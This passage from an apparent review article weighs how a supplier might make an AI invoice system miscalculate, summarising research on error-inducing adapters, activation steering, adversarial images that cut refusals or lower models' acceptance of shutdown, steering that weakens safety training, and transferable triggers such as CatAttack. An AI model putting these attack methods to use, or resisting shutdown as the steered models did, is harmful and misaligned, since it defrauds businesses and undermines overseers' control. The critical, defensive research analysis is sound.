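Five of the six shares rose. Both models favoured rounding more on problems designed to make it a poor choice, and the 30B model's increase of eight percentage points is more than five times its margin of error. Across all the traps, rounding replaced decomposition as the 30B model's preferred heuristic. The choice of numbers can therefore push a model towards a heuristic that is poorly suited to those numbers. Of the forced-completion results, this one best supports the warning.

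The dataset on Hugging Face lists an expected type of error for each trap, but Balter and colleagues report only how the traps changed preferences, not whether the models made those errors. With 30 traps divided among three heuristics, a few unusual problems could account for much of a shift.

The experimenters wrote the traps from their own knowledge of arithmetic, not from the probe, and then used forced completion to measure how the models responded. Someone who wanted to exploit such traps could skip that measurement and count the target model's wrong answers.

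### Adapters for single heuristics

Balter and colleagues trained three adapters for each of the two models, one per heuristic. A program generated about 1,000 worked solutions for each adapter, of which roughly 850 were used for training and the rest for deciding when to stop. The rounding solutions, for example, included products of two numbers equally far above and below a round number, such as 103 × 97 = 100² − 3² = 9,991. None of the training problems appeared in the test.

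The experimenters then compared each adapted model with the original on the 144 test problems, making 432 comparisons for each model size. With the 30B model, 113 answers went from right to wrong and one went from wrong to right. With the 235B model, 117 went from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. If the original models were as accurate here as on the typed problems in the probe, the adapters made about half of the correct answers wrong.

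The adapters also changed which opening the model preferred in 313 of the 432 comparisons for the 30B model and 291 for the 235B model. Far fewer answers changed between right and wrong, so in at least 199 comparisons for the smaller model and 170 for the larger one, the preferred heuristic changed while the answer stayed right or stayed wrong. A model's preferred opening is evidently a poor guide to whether its answer will be correct.

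Balter and colleagues suggest that the original models contain a well-tuned "router", which picks a suitable procedure for each problem, and that the adapters interfere with it. Their control experiment makes this hard to confirm. They trained another adapter on solutions with the same general format but no heuristic-specific calculations, and it too almost always made answers worse when it changed them. Forcing one heuristic on every problem therefore can't be the whole explanation. Training on short, uniform solutions may have made the models worse at writing out their work. Balter and colleagues limit their conclusion to the way they trained these adapters.

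Unlike a backdoor, these adapters damaged arithmetic broadly, and the control suggests that the damage was not aimed at any particular kind of problem. A company would probably notice when the model failed half of the multiplications it used to get right.

The damage might not have made the supplier money anyway. The only recurring error the experimenters identified in the wrong answers was a missing partial product, which lowers the total. They found it in 12 cases for the smaller model and eight for the larger.

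### Similarity between the adapters

Balter and colleagues also measured whether the three adapters changed a model in similar ways. They compared the updates using cosine similarity. If u and v are two updates, each written out as one long list of numbers, it is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The result is 1 if the updates point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It averaged 0.11 between adapters for different heuristics in the 30B model and 0.04 in the 235B model. The experimenters took these low values as a sign that the heuristics rely on different parts of the model.

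This would interest an attacker who hoped to damage one procedure and leave the others intact. But when the experimenters retrained an adapter for the same heuristic from a different random starting point, the similarity between the two versions was only 0.26 for the smaller model and 0.15 for the larger, or angles of about 75 and 82 degrees. Near-right angles alone therefore don't show that an update is specific to its heuristic. Part of each update does seem to be specific, though, because adapters for the same heuristic were more alike than adapters for different ones.

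*LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.424 between adapters that differ only in their random starting points, and cautions that low similarity does not establish that two adapters function independently. It also gives an expected absolute similarity of about 0.0002 for two random directions in a space of about 14 million dimensions, a figure that shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. The heuristic adapters are hundreds of times more alike than that. They may share what the models learned from the format of the solutions, which would fit the damage done by the control adapter.

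Making the updates from different adapters orthogonal doesn't guarantee that their effects stay separate. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) forced the updates to be exactly orthogonal before combining them for image generation, but users saw no improvement in how faithfully the pictures showed the intended concepts.

### Comparison with plain querying

Plain querying is a hard baseline for the diagnostic methods to beat. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, gave GPT-5.2 multiplications of increasing size and asked for only the answer. The model correctly answered all 15,876 multiplications in which both numbers were at most 126, but for 127 × 82 it answered 10,314 instead of 10,414. Black-box access was enough to find this error, and anyone who knows about it can test it again with one query.

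Sato also used a form of forced completion, on open Qwen2.5 models, and here it did make the search faster. Sato attached the correct product to the problem and checked whether each of its digits was the model's first choice, rather than scoring an opening. A model has to run four times to write the four digits of 28 × 43 = 1204, but only once to check them all. If every digit is the first choice, the model would have answered correctly. If one isn't, the model's first choice might just have been a comma, as in 1,204, so doubtful cases need an ordinary query.

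This made the search for the first error 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast for the four models timed. Further computing shortcuts brought the largest speed-up to about 11 times. Forced completion works here because it scores the answer itself, whereas the openings for the heuristics measure something that may have little to do with the answer. But the method finds the same errors that ordinary queries would, and it applies only when the model answers without writing out its work.

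The saving is also small in absolute terms. On one consumer graphics card, checking all 9,801 products up to 99 × 99 took 30 seconds for a model with seven billion parameters, even without the additional shortcuts. An attacker who can run the model therefore has little reason to reduce computation on such small problems, while one who can't run it has no access to the losses unless the commercial service exposes them.

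Both approaches produce maps that depend on how the question is phrased. Sato tried five phrasings of the same request on Qwen2.5-14B. The model made no errors on numbers up to 26 with one phrasing and up to 43 with another. A supplier who doesn't know the instructions in the company's system can't be sure which map applies.

A new probe would also have to improve on predictions made from arithmetic load alone, which already predicts many of the errors and which anyone can calculate without access to a model. Balter and colleagues do not report testing whether their losses predict errors better than load does, or whether combining the two improves prediction. A fair test would be to rank problems with the same load by loss and check whether the wrong answers cluster at one end.

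The 144 test problems might not be suitable for this, because their loads are puzzling. The reported average load of 177.4 fits the models' accuracy only if the set mixes short problems with very long ones, but the worked examples for the three heuristics have loads of 12, 16 and 36. If the rounding and decomposition problems are all short, the columnar problems would have to average a load of about 460, which means multiplying ten- or eleven-digit numbers.

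The abstract in the published conference proceedings doesn't mention the average, but the data files on Hugging Face list the load of every problem, so a short calculation would show whether the figure is correct. If the set is such a mixture, load alone should predict most of the right and wrong answers, and the losses should add little to the prediction.

### Prospects for a better probe

The weaknesses of this probe don't rule out better ones. The strongest case for the warning comes from research on probes that read activations instead of losses. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained simple detectors on a model's activations while it added three-digit numbers. The detectors predicted whether the model's answer was right with more than 90% accuracy. Other probes could recover the correct sum from the activations even when the model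 gave a wrong one. The method also worked on school word problems that involve only addition.

A detector like this could save an attacker many queries. Suppose that a model gets eight multiplications in a thousand wrong, and that a detector correctly classifies 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. It would flag about seven of the eight errors, along with about 99 problems that the model gets right. The attacker would then check about 106 problems instead of 1,000 and miss about one error. The false alarms would matter little to an attacker who knows the correct products and can test each flagged problem.

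The saving would be greatest for models that write long answers. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested how early a probe can predict success on MATH, a set of competition problems. After only four tokens of reasoning, the probe ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 84% of the time. An attacker could discard most of the unpromising problems at that point without waiting for hundreds or thousands more tokens. However, the probe was partly detecting how easy each question was, and for multiplication, load provides much of that information without a probe.

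Problem length can't easily explain the result for addition, because three-digit additions are all about the same length. The detectors must have picked up something else, perhaps the number of carries or a sign that the calculation was going wrong. If detectors also worked on multiplications of equal load, they could find failures that the accuracy curves miss.

Such a detector requires white-box access, so a supplier would have to train it on an open model and rely on it transferring to the target model. A company that runs an open model already has the activations and can use the detector on its own invoices. Sun and colleagues used their detector with this kind of access, asking the model to redo only the steps flagged as likely wrong, which raised its accuracy and left most of the correct answers unchanged.

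## Experiments with activation steering

The detectors in Sun and colleagues' experiment predict wrong answers by reading a model's activations, without changing them. Activation steering changes the activations, so it might cause wrong answers. Balter and colleagues did not test steering, and most of the evidence on it comes from experiments on text models. For the invoice system, the question is whether anyone could use steering to make a model miscalculate without the company noticing.

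### Direction, strength and layer

A steering vector is usually the difference between a model's average activations on two contrasting sets of inputs. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) used altered pictures, such as a blue banana, as one set and the originals, such as a yellow banana, as the other. If the average activations were (3, 1) for the altered pictures and (1, 2) for the originals, the vector would be (2, −1). Adding it to the activations for a yellow banana would move them towards those for a blue one.

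Text inputs can be matched more closely. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) ran a model twice on each multiple-choice question, using inputs identical except for the answer letter at the end. One letter marked an answer that showed a trait, such as telling users what they want to hear, and the other marked an answer that didn't. Because the question is the same in both runs, much of its influence cancels out when one run's activations are subtracted from the other's.

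The steering strength, α, determines how far the activations move. *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) tested several strengths on a model that navigates using images and instructions. After the appearance of its surroundings changed, the model reasoned before acting only 3% of the time. Steering raised this to 20% at the lowest strength and 100% at the highest. Random vectors left it at 3% or less, so the effect depended on the direction of steering. Steering also helped the model recover from mistakes in real-world trials, but a human operator had to notice each mistake and switch the steering on.

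Steering a model too strongly makes it incoherent. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) increased the strength of one of their steering vectors, and the average coherence of the answers fell from 94 out of 100 to 4. A saboteur would therefore have to find a strength that changes the answers without making them obvious nonsense.

The effect of a steering vector also depends on the layer where it is added. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained a single vector at each of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B in turn and measured average accuracy on six sets of maths problems. A vector in the middle of the network brought accuracy to about 40%, and one at the last layer brought it to 29%. Accuracy was only 21% at two layers near the end, although it was 36% and 38% at the layers on either side of them.

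### Steering mathematical reasoning

Sinii and colleagues trained their vectors with reinforcement learning instead of computing them from contrasting examples. They started with vectors of zeros, kept the model's weights fixed, and adjusted the vectors so that the model got more final answers right. As a reference point for the single-layer results, they also used vectors trained at all layers together. The table compares these with ordinary fine-tuning, using average accuracy on the same six sets of problems. "Sampled" means the software picked each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

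| Model | Original, sampled | Original, always the likeliest token | With vectors, sampled | Fully fine-tuned, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 14.3% | 24.8% | 42.9% | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 11.7% | 21.5% | 25.8% | 26.4% |

The vectors did almost as well as full fine-tuning, but part of the gain was available without any training. The vectors raised Llama's accuracy by 14 percentage points, and always picking the most likely token would have raised it by 10 without them. For Qwen, the same change accounts for about 10 of the 29 points gained.

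The steering vector at Qwen's last layer mainly made the model more likely to begin its answer with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, produced about three quarters of the same improvement. An effect discovered with white-box access can therefore sometimes be reproduced by changing the input, which needs much less access.

Reasoning models often stop to reconsider what they have written, sometimes repeatedly. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) used steering to reduce the time a model wasted this way. An earlier method, SEAL, finds these moments by looking for words such as "wait" and "verify", then subtracts the average activation during ordinary working from the average at these moments. Zhuang and colleagues suspected that many of these words did not signal actual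 reconsidering. They took 541 of these moments and restarted the model ten times from just before each one. The model did not reconsider in any of the ten runs for 54% of the moments, and it reconsidered in at least eight runs for only 6.7%.

They built a new vector from the 36 moments that passed this test, removed the part associated with the questions' subject matter, and steered the model in the opposite direction to make it reconsider less. They computed both vectors on the first model and reused them on the other two. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

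| Model | No steering | SEAL vector | New vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 60.8% | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 81.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 72.6% | 75.2% | 81.2% |

Telling the first model to reflect less brought its accuracy to 67.2%, which was lower than with steering. But steering may not have made the model better at mathematics. Part of the gain probably came from finishing more answers within the limit of 4,096 tokens, since steering shortened the average answer from 1,547 words to 1,008. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the unsteered model's accuracy was only 18.2%, which suggests that it often ran out of tokens before reaching an answer.

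The same experiment provides the clearest evidence that steering can damage reasoning. Under the tighter limit, steering the first model towards more reconsideration with the SEAL vector reduced its accuracy from 18.2% to 3.8%. Zhuang and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong answers were unfinished, but the model probably kept reconsidering its answer until it hit the limit. On an invoice, this would probably produce no total, and someone at the company would have to look into it, which wouldn't help a supplier who needs a plausible wrong total to be overpaid.

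Moving vectors between models gave mixed results. Sinii and colleagues tried 14 pairings of closely related models, such as a general model and its mathematical version, and compared each gain with what the receiving model got from its own vectors. The best pairing achieved 94% of that gain, and the median was about a third. In one pairing, the transferred vectors worsened the model's performance by about a third as much as its own vectors had improved it. The two studies moved vectors only between models with the same architecture, so they provide little evidence about transfer to an unrelated model.

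A supplier who can't access the receiving model's activations can't use a steering vector, even one that transfers perfectly. An intruder who controlled the company's computers would have easier options, such as changing the payment.

### Reliability across inputs

Steering can produce an improvement on average but have no effect, or the opposite of the intended effect, on many inputs. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied this using 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality. For each question, Braun compared the model's preference between two answers with and without steering, and counted how often the preference moved the wrong way.

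Steering was more reliable when the differences within pairs of contrasting examples pointed in similar directions. If one pair differs by (2, 0) and another by (0, 2), the average difference is (1, 1), which matches neither well. Braun concluded that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

Braun also built vectors for the same behaviour from differently worded prompts. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. This is another reason for caution about the near-right angles between Balter and colleagues' adapters, because those adapters could still have similar effects.

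Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a way to predict whether a vector will work before anyone tries it. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻).

Here μ is the steering vector, so the numerator is the squared distance between the averages of the two sets. The denominator is the sum of the variances within each set. If the averages are 2 apart and each set has a total variance of 10, the ratio is 4/20, or 0.2. Halving both variances doubles the ratio to 0.4. Across six models and 38 sets of questions, the correlation between this ratio and the effect of steering was 0.76, so the ratio accounted for about 58% of the variation in the effect.

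Bhattarai and Alhanai point out that such a measure could also help someone find the behaviours that are easiest to manipulate. But it requires white-box access, and they tested it only on multiple-choice questions, not on calculations that a model writes out.

Sun and colleagues detected arithmetic errors, but this doesn't guarantee that steering could cause them. A detector can use any direction that separates right answers from wrong ones, while a standard steering vector uses only the difference between the two groups' average activations. Braun illustrates how two groups can overlap heavily along the line between their averages and still be easy to separate along another line. A detector would then work well, but a vector built from the averages might not.

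Unreliability matters more to the supplier than to a researcher who wants a higher average score. The supplier can't freely choose 689 and $478, so a vector that disrupts many multiplications might have no effect on this one or push its total in the wrong direction.

### Side effects on safety training

Steering can also change behaviour it was not meant to affect. Li, Fastowski and colleagues steered six open text models with vectors for traits such as openness and sycophancy, none of which was meant to affect refusals, and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. When combined with simple jailbreaks, some vectors raised the compliance rate by as much as 57 percentage points and others lowered it by as much as 50. Without a jailbreak, the change was usually less than 15 points.

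The effect depended on whether a vector pointed towards or away from the direction associated with refusing. In five of the six models, this overlap explained at least 85% of the differences in effect between vectors, but in the smallest model it explained almost none. Removing the overlapping part of a vector reduced its effect on refusals. This is stronger evidence than the correlation alone because the experimenters changed the suspected cause directly.

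Cao and colleagues found that a steering vector derived from fine-tuning on insecure code made a model more likely to give harmful answers. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code, subtracted the original model's activations from the copy's, and added the average difference to the original model's activations. On two sets of harmful requests, the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent rose from 0% to 23% on one and 35% on the other. For the fine-tuned copy, the shares were 20% and 29%. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so the result does not apply to steering in general.

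Although these experiments measured refusals rather than arithmetic, they are relevant to the warning because they show how hard it can be to change only one of a model's behaviors. A vector meant to make a model multiply incorrectly might also change its answers to other questions, which a company could notice even if it never checked the totals. A company that steers its own model to save time faces a similar problem, since the vector could unintentionally weaken the model's safety training.

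### Steering through an image

A supplier can't directly alter the activations of a company's model, but every image the supplier sends affects them. In *VISOR*, Phute and Balakrishnan (2025) reproduced the effects of steering vectors with images alone. They computed the activations that a vector would produce, then adjusted an image until it produced similar ones. Making such an image requires white-box access to the model, but anyone who can submit images can then use it.

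They tested the method on LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2, open models from 2023 and 2024. For each behaviour, the test questions had two answers, only one of which showed the behaviour. The score is the probability of that answer as a percentage of the two answers' combined probability, averaged over all the questions. For example, probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 give a score of 75. The table compares images with ordinary steering vectors for increasing and decreasing each behaviour. "Accepting shutdown" also covers accepting similar instructions, such as to delete files.

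| Behaviour and model | No steering | Increase, vector | Increase, image | Decrease, vector | Decrease, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, LLaVA-1.5 | 64.3 | 93.4 | 83.1 | 33.4 | 41.7 |
| Refusal, Idefics2 | 52.0 | 81.7 | 94.0 | 30.0 | 23.1 |
| Accepting shutdown, LLaVA-1.5 | 52.3 | 61.2 | 60.2 | 41.0 | 37.2 |
| Accepting shutdown, Idefics2 | 45.6 | 62.5 | 67.5 | 31.3 | 34.4 |
| Sycophancy, LLaVA-1.5 | 69.1 | 72.6 | 69.8 | 39.4 | 39.3 |
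| Sycophancy, Idefics2 | 75.5 | 75.6 | 75.6 | 36.7 | 39.4 |

The images did about as well as the vectors, with a stronger effect in five of the 12 comparisons, a weaker effect in six, and one tie. Written instructions worked well for increasing refusal, but instructions meant to decrease it raised the scores slightly. However, all these scores come from a kind of forced completion, so they don't show what the models would have written by themselves.

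The result most relevant to the invoice system comes from MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 57 subjects. Phute and Balakrishnan also gave the models about 14,000 MMLU questions while showing them the steering images, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.1 percentage points from its starting level of about 49%. An image can evidently change how a model responds to a request without impairing its ability to answer ordinary questions, which counts against the view that this experiment shows how to break reasoning.

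The experimenters weren't trying to break reasoning, though, and an image designed to do so might do more damage. MMLU is also multiple-choice, so scores on it are weak evidence of whether a model would still carry digits correctly when computing 689 × 478.

The supplier also has to keep the photo of the invoice readable, which leaves much less room for changes than there was in *VISOR++*, a follow-up by Balakrishnan and Phute (2025). There, the method could change every pixel by any amount because the image didn't have to show anything in particular.

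In the follow-up, Balakrishnan and Phute also tested whether images made to work on both LLaVA-1.5 and Idefics2 would transfer to seven other models, including three closed ones. The images meant to reduce refusal lowered it by 29 and 23 points on the two models used to make them. Among the closed models, they lowered it by 2.6 points on GPT-4V and 0.7 on GPT-4-Turbo, and did not lower it on Claude Sonnet 3.5.

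Among closed models, GPT-4-Turbo showed the largest effect. Its acceptance of shutdown and similar instructions fell from 38.8% to 31.2%, a difference of about 23 answers out of 300. Its sycophancy also fell by 7 points, but that test had only 50 questions, so the change amounts to three or four answers and could easily be chance. Claude Sonnet 3.5 barely changed on any of the three behaviours.

Balakrishnan and Phute describe this transfer as weak but encouraging, and warn that a more general image "could in principle suppress refusals" across models. Their warning has more evidence behind it than Balter and colleagues' does, because Balakrishnan and Phute built the images and tested them on closed models. But the images targeted attitudes, not calculations, and those closed models are now several generations old.

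### Arithmetic errors in multimodal models

No published experiment appears to have used steering to cause or correct arithmetic errors in a multimodal model. The closest is *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026), which tested whether steering could help Qwen2.5-VL-7B answer questions about pictures of board games when the right answer depended on the rules. The experimenters moved the model's activations in a late layer towards those from a matching example of the same game. Accuracy rose most in Reversi and in Dots and Boxes, while the gains in Connect Four were limited.

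The method relied on a separate predictor that first identified the rule and answer for each question. When the predictor was unreliable, steering helped less. Using a predictor is practical for a game with only a few possible answers, but the product of two three-digit numbers can take hundreds of thousands of values, and a predictor that could choose the right one would already have done most of the multiplication.

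Causing errors may be easier than correcting them because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Balter and colleagues' adapters unintentionally made multiplication worse, and a badly chosen vector might do the same. Causing an error that is useful to an attacker is harder. Turning $329,342 into $339,342, for example, requires changing only one digit. A standard steering vector moves the activations in the same direction whatever the numbers are, and nobody has shown that any such direction adds one to the ten-thousands digit.

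### Steering as a defence

The people who run a model have the access that steering requires, so defenders can use steering more easily than outsiders can. A common defence is to add a vector that makes the model more likely to refuse, but the model may then refuse harmless requests as well.

Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, tried to avoid this with a method called NullSteer. It first finds the directions in which the activations for harmless inputs lie and then ignores them when deciding how to steer:

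h′ = h + λΔPh.

The matrix P removes the part of an activation that lies in the harmless directions, Δ turns the remainder into a push towards refusal, and λ sets the strength of that push. For example, suppose the activations for harmless inputs always have a second entry of zero. P would then keep only the second entry. It maps a harmless activation of (3, 0) to (0, 0), so the model runs as usual. It maps an activation of (3, 2) to (0, 2), which Δ turns into a push towards refusal. Real activations don't separate this neatly, so the protection for harmless requests is only approximate.

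Zhu and colleagues tested NullSteer against images designed to make models produce harmful answers. Under the strongest attack on MiniGPT-4, an open model, 7.3% of attempts succeeded with NullSteer, compared with 9.1% with an earlier steering defence and 37.3% with a defence that converts unsafe images into text. The difference between the two steering defences is small, about two of the 110 test prompts. With NullSteer, performance on general tests stayed close to that of the unprotected model. None of these defences would help with the invoice, because a request to multiply 689 by 478 contains nothing harmful for the model to refuse.

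## Tests of whether misleading inputs transfer between models

Balakrishnan and Phute's steering images had large effects on the two open models used to make them but small effects on closed models. Weak transfer to closed models is also an obstacle for inputs meant to cause arithmetic errors.

Repeatedly querying a closed model costs money and leaves a record with the provider. Searching for misleading inputs on an open model with white-box methods is cheap and private, but it is of little use against a closed model unless those inputs transfer.

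Measuring transfer requires comparing the target model's errors on the altered problems with its errors on the originals and on randomly altered versions. Suppose a search finds 100 altered problems that mislead an open model, and a closed model gets 20 of them wrong. If the closed model also gets 15 of the original problems wrong, the alterations account for only five errors. If random alterations of the same size would have caused those five as well, the search on the open model did not contribute to the closed model's errors.

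### Adversarial arithmetic in 2023

In an early test, reported in *Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic*, Freeman, Culp and colleagues (2023) asked models to add two numbers between 1 and 10, but placed a false argument before the end of the question. One language model wrote the arguments, each aimed at a particular wrong answer, and a second model answered the question. The researchers kept the arguments that worked. The procedure needed only black-box access.

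Every model tested, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2, gave wrong answers to some of these questions. Inducing a specific wrong answer was almost as easy as inducing any wrong answer. Large errors were usually easier to induce than small ones, and the bigger PaLM 2 models were not clearly more resistant than the smaller ones.

The experimenters also tried each model's arguments on the other models. GPT-4's arguments worked best against all of them, and the Claude models were the most resistant. An argument could therefore transfer between companies' models, but its chance of success depended on both the model that wrote it and the model that received it.

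The supplier would benefit from choosing which wrong answer the model gives, since most ways of inducing an error leave its direction to chance. But the argument would have to appear on the invoice, where a clerk could read it. The experiment is also weak evidence about calculation, because the models could add such small numbers and went along with a false statement, which Freeman and colleagues relate to sycophancy. Their test prompts ended partway through an equation, so a model only had to continue a text that already contained the wrong answer. Training against such arguments made models more resistant but not immune.

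### CatAttack

A later attack, CatAttack, uses irrelevant text instead of an argument. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for text that makes a model fail at mathematics without changing the problem itself.

Their main target was DeepSeek R1, an open model that is slow and expensive to attack directly because it writes out long reasoning before it answers. They therefore searched for misleading text using DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model from the same family. They started with 2,000 problems and set aside 382 that V3 already got wrong. For each of the other 1,618, GPT-4o added text before or after the problem and kept revising it, for up to 20 attempts, until V3 gave a wrong answer. The search succeeded for 574 problems, or 35%.

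Random errors may account for much of that 35%. A model that errs at random on 2% of its attempts would fail a third of the problems at least once in 20 attempts, even if the added text had no effect. Giving V3 the same number of attempts at the unaltered problems would show how much the text contributed.

Rajeev and colleagues then gave the 574 altered problems to R1, which got 114 of them wrong, a transfer rate of 20%. When they checked these failures by hand, only 60% of the altered problems still had the same meaning as the originals, and R1's answer was actually wrong on about 80% of those. If both percentages apply to all 114, about 55 genuine errors remain, or just under 10% of the 574. R1 might have got some of those problems wrong even without the added text.

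They chose three triggers from the successful alterations. The triggers are short texts that can accompany any problem: a piece of general financial advice, some trivia about cats, and a question that suggests a number as the answer. They ran each problem in a separate set of 225 several times with and without the triggers. R1's error rate was 1.5% without a trigger and 4.5% with the triggers, counting a problem as failed if any of the three led to a wrong answer.

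The abstract describes this as an increase of more than 300%. The error rate tripled from 1.5% to 4.5%, which is an increase of 200%, or a rise to 300% of the original rate. Accuracy fell by three percentage points, from 98.5% to 95.5%, which amounts to about seven more errors on 225 problems. The relative increase is large because the starting error rate was so low. For a model that already got 30% of the problems wrong, three more percentage points would be an increase of only 10%.

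The trade publication SafetyNews reported that the conference version of the study covered more models and found increases of up to 700%. The size of the effect is unclear without the starting rate, since a 700% increase could be a rise from 0.5% to 4% or from 10% to 80%.

The combined figure has another weakness, which is that it gives the model three chances to fail. If R1 makes random errors on 1.5% of its attempts, the chance of at least one error in three ordinary attempts is

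1 − (1 − 0.015)³ = 4.4%.

This is almost exactly the rate the experimenters found with the triggers. The table repeats the calculation for the other model they tested, a version of Qwen-32B trained on R1's outputs, and gives each entry as a multiple of the model's ordinary error rate. The Qwen model's error rate was 8.0% with the triggers and about 2.8% without them.

| Condition | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen-32B trained on R1 |
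|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 1.7 | 1.94 |
| Trivia about cats | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| Question suggesting a number | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Failure with any of the three triggers | 3.0 | 2.83 |
| Expected from three attempts without triggers | 2.95 | 2.92 |

The last row assumes that errors are random. If R1 instead failed the same few problems every time, three attempts without triggers would give an error rate little higher than 1.5%, and the triggers would account for the rest. The results for single triggers don't depend on this assumption, and they show a smaller effect. The most effective trigger doubled R1's error rate from 1.5% to 3%, which is three or four extra errors in 225 problems. According to the abstract, the trivia about cats more than doubles the chance of an error, but it had no effect on R1 in the results table.

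A supplier could print an irrelevant sentence on an invoice without raising much suspicion. GPT-5.4's accuracy curve predicts errors on 0.8% of multiplications the size of the invoice's. If such a trigger tripled that rate to 2.4%, the model would still get the total right more than 97% of the time. The supplier also couldn't control the error. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer was about 171, the added question suggested 175, and the model answered 160.

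The evidence for transfer to closed models is weaker still. For OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, Rajeev and colleagues report how much longer the answers became, but not how many were wrong. With a trigger, 10% of o1's answers and 6% of o3-mini's were more than twice as long as the model's answers to the same problems without one. Some of this may be chance, because the length of a reasoning model's answer can vary between runs. Longer answers cost the company money, and if it caps their length, some might end before the model reaches a total, but neither problem would make the company overpay the supplier.

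### New numbers in old problems

Changing the numbers in a problem tests a model without adding anything misleading. In *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026) gave new numbers to school word problems and kept the reasoning the same. In one original problem, someone sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. The new version has 30 friends and a fifth as many, for a total of 36.

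To rewrite each problem, GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, turned it into a formula and proposed new numbers, and code computed the new answer from the formula. GPT-OSS then listed the words to replace, and the code replaced them. The experimenters used only problems that GPT-OSS had solved in their original form, and gave the rewritten versions to GPT-OSS and two other models.

On GSM8K problems, they report that accuracy fell by 12 to 26 percentage points. But they measured every drop from 100%, reasoning that the source model had solved all the original problems. Only GPT-OSS had done so; the other two models had got more than a sixth of the original GSM8K problems wrong, and some of those may be among the rewritten ones. The table compares the published drops with the difference between each model's accuracy on the 2,000 original problems and on the 732 rewritten ones.

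| Model | Original problems | Rewritten problems | Published drop | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.35% | 74.18% | 25.82 | 7.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 82.95% | 80.60% | 19.40 | 2.35 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.25% | 87.84% | 12.16 | 6.41 |

The last column probably understates the effect, since problems that GPT-OSS can solve are likely to be easier than average for the other models too. In the published counts, Gemma solved 1,627 of the 2,000 original problems and GPT-OSS solved 1,885, so Gemma's accuracy on the problems that GPT-OSS solved must have been between 80% and 86%. If the 732 rewritten problems are typical of these, the new numbers lowered Gemma's accuracy by 6 to 12 percentage points. The same reasoning gives a drop of 1 to 7 points for DeepSeek-R1.

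Selection also inflates the drop for GPT-OSS itself. The model solved each chosen problem once, and some of those successes were probably lucky. It would get some of the same problems wrong on a second attempt with the original numbers, so the new numbers must account for less than the full 12-point drop.

The results on MAWPS and MultiArith, the two simpler collections, show how much the selection of problems matters. Barker and colleagues report drops of at most 3.4 points on these collections, but all three models were more accurate on the rewritten problems than on the full original sets. DeepSeek-R1, for example, rose from 88% to 97% on MAWPS. The new numbers are unlikely to explain this increase. Choosing problems that GPT-OSS could solve probably left out harder ones and those with faulty answer keys.

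Faulty rewriting could account for more of the drop on GSM8K. If a problem's new wording doesn't match its new formula, a model that reasons correctly gets marked wrong. Only 39% of the GSM8K problems passed the checks, compared with 94% and 96% for the simpler collections, and the checks were mostly automatic. One of the three extra examples that the paper prints as valid appears to contain a mistake, a stray dollar sign that turns three place settings into "$3 place settings". GPT-OSS failed 89 of the 732 rewritten problems, so at most 89 can be faulty if every faulty problem counts as a failure. Even 30 would account for four of the 12 points. Checking the problems that all three models failed would be a quick way to find faulty ones.

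The study is only indirect evidence about transfer. Its accuracy figures show that several models have trouble with the same set of problems, but two models with 80% accuracy could fail on entirely different problems in that set. An attacker who relies on transfer needs to know how often the target also gets wrong a particular problem that GPT-OSS gets wrong.

### Misleading prefixes and altered images

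Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured transfer directly in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, though not on arithmetic. Latent reasoning models save time by doing their intermediate reasoning in a few internal vectors instead of writing it out. The researchers attacked text models with misleading prefixes and multimodal models with altered images, but tested transfer only with the images.

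The tests on the text models used white-box access to find a few tokens to place before each problem. The accuracy of CODI, one of the latent reasoning models, fell from 56% to 4% on GSM8K. Llama-3.2-1B, which writes out its reasoning, fell from 41% to 25%. Numbers in the prefix caused much of CODI's drop. With slightly shorter prefixes, its accuracy was 8% when the search could use any token and 26% when it was limited to tokens without numbers. This may matter for invoices, which contain many numbers unrelated to the multiplication, such as dates and part numbers.

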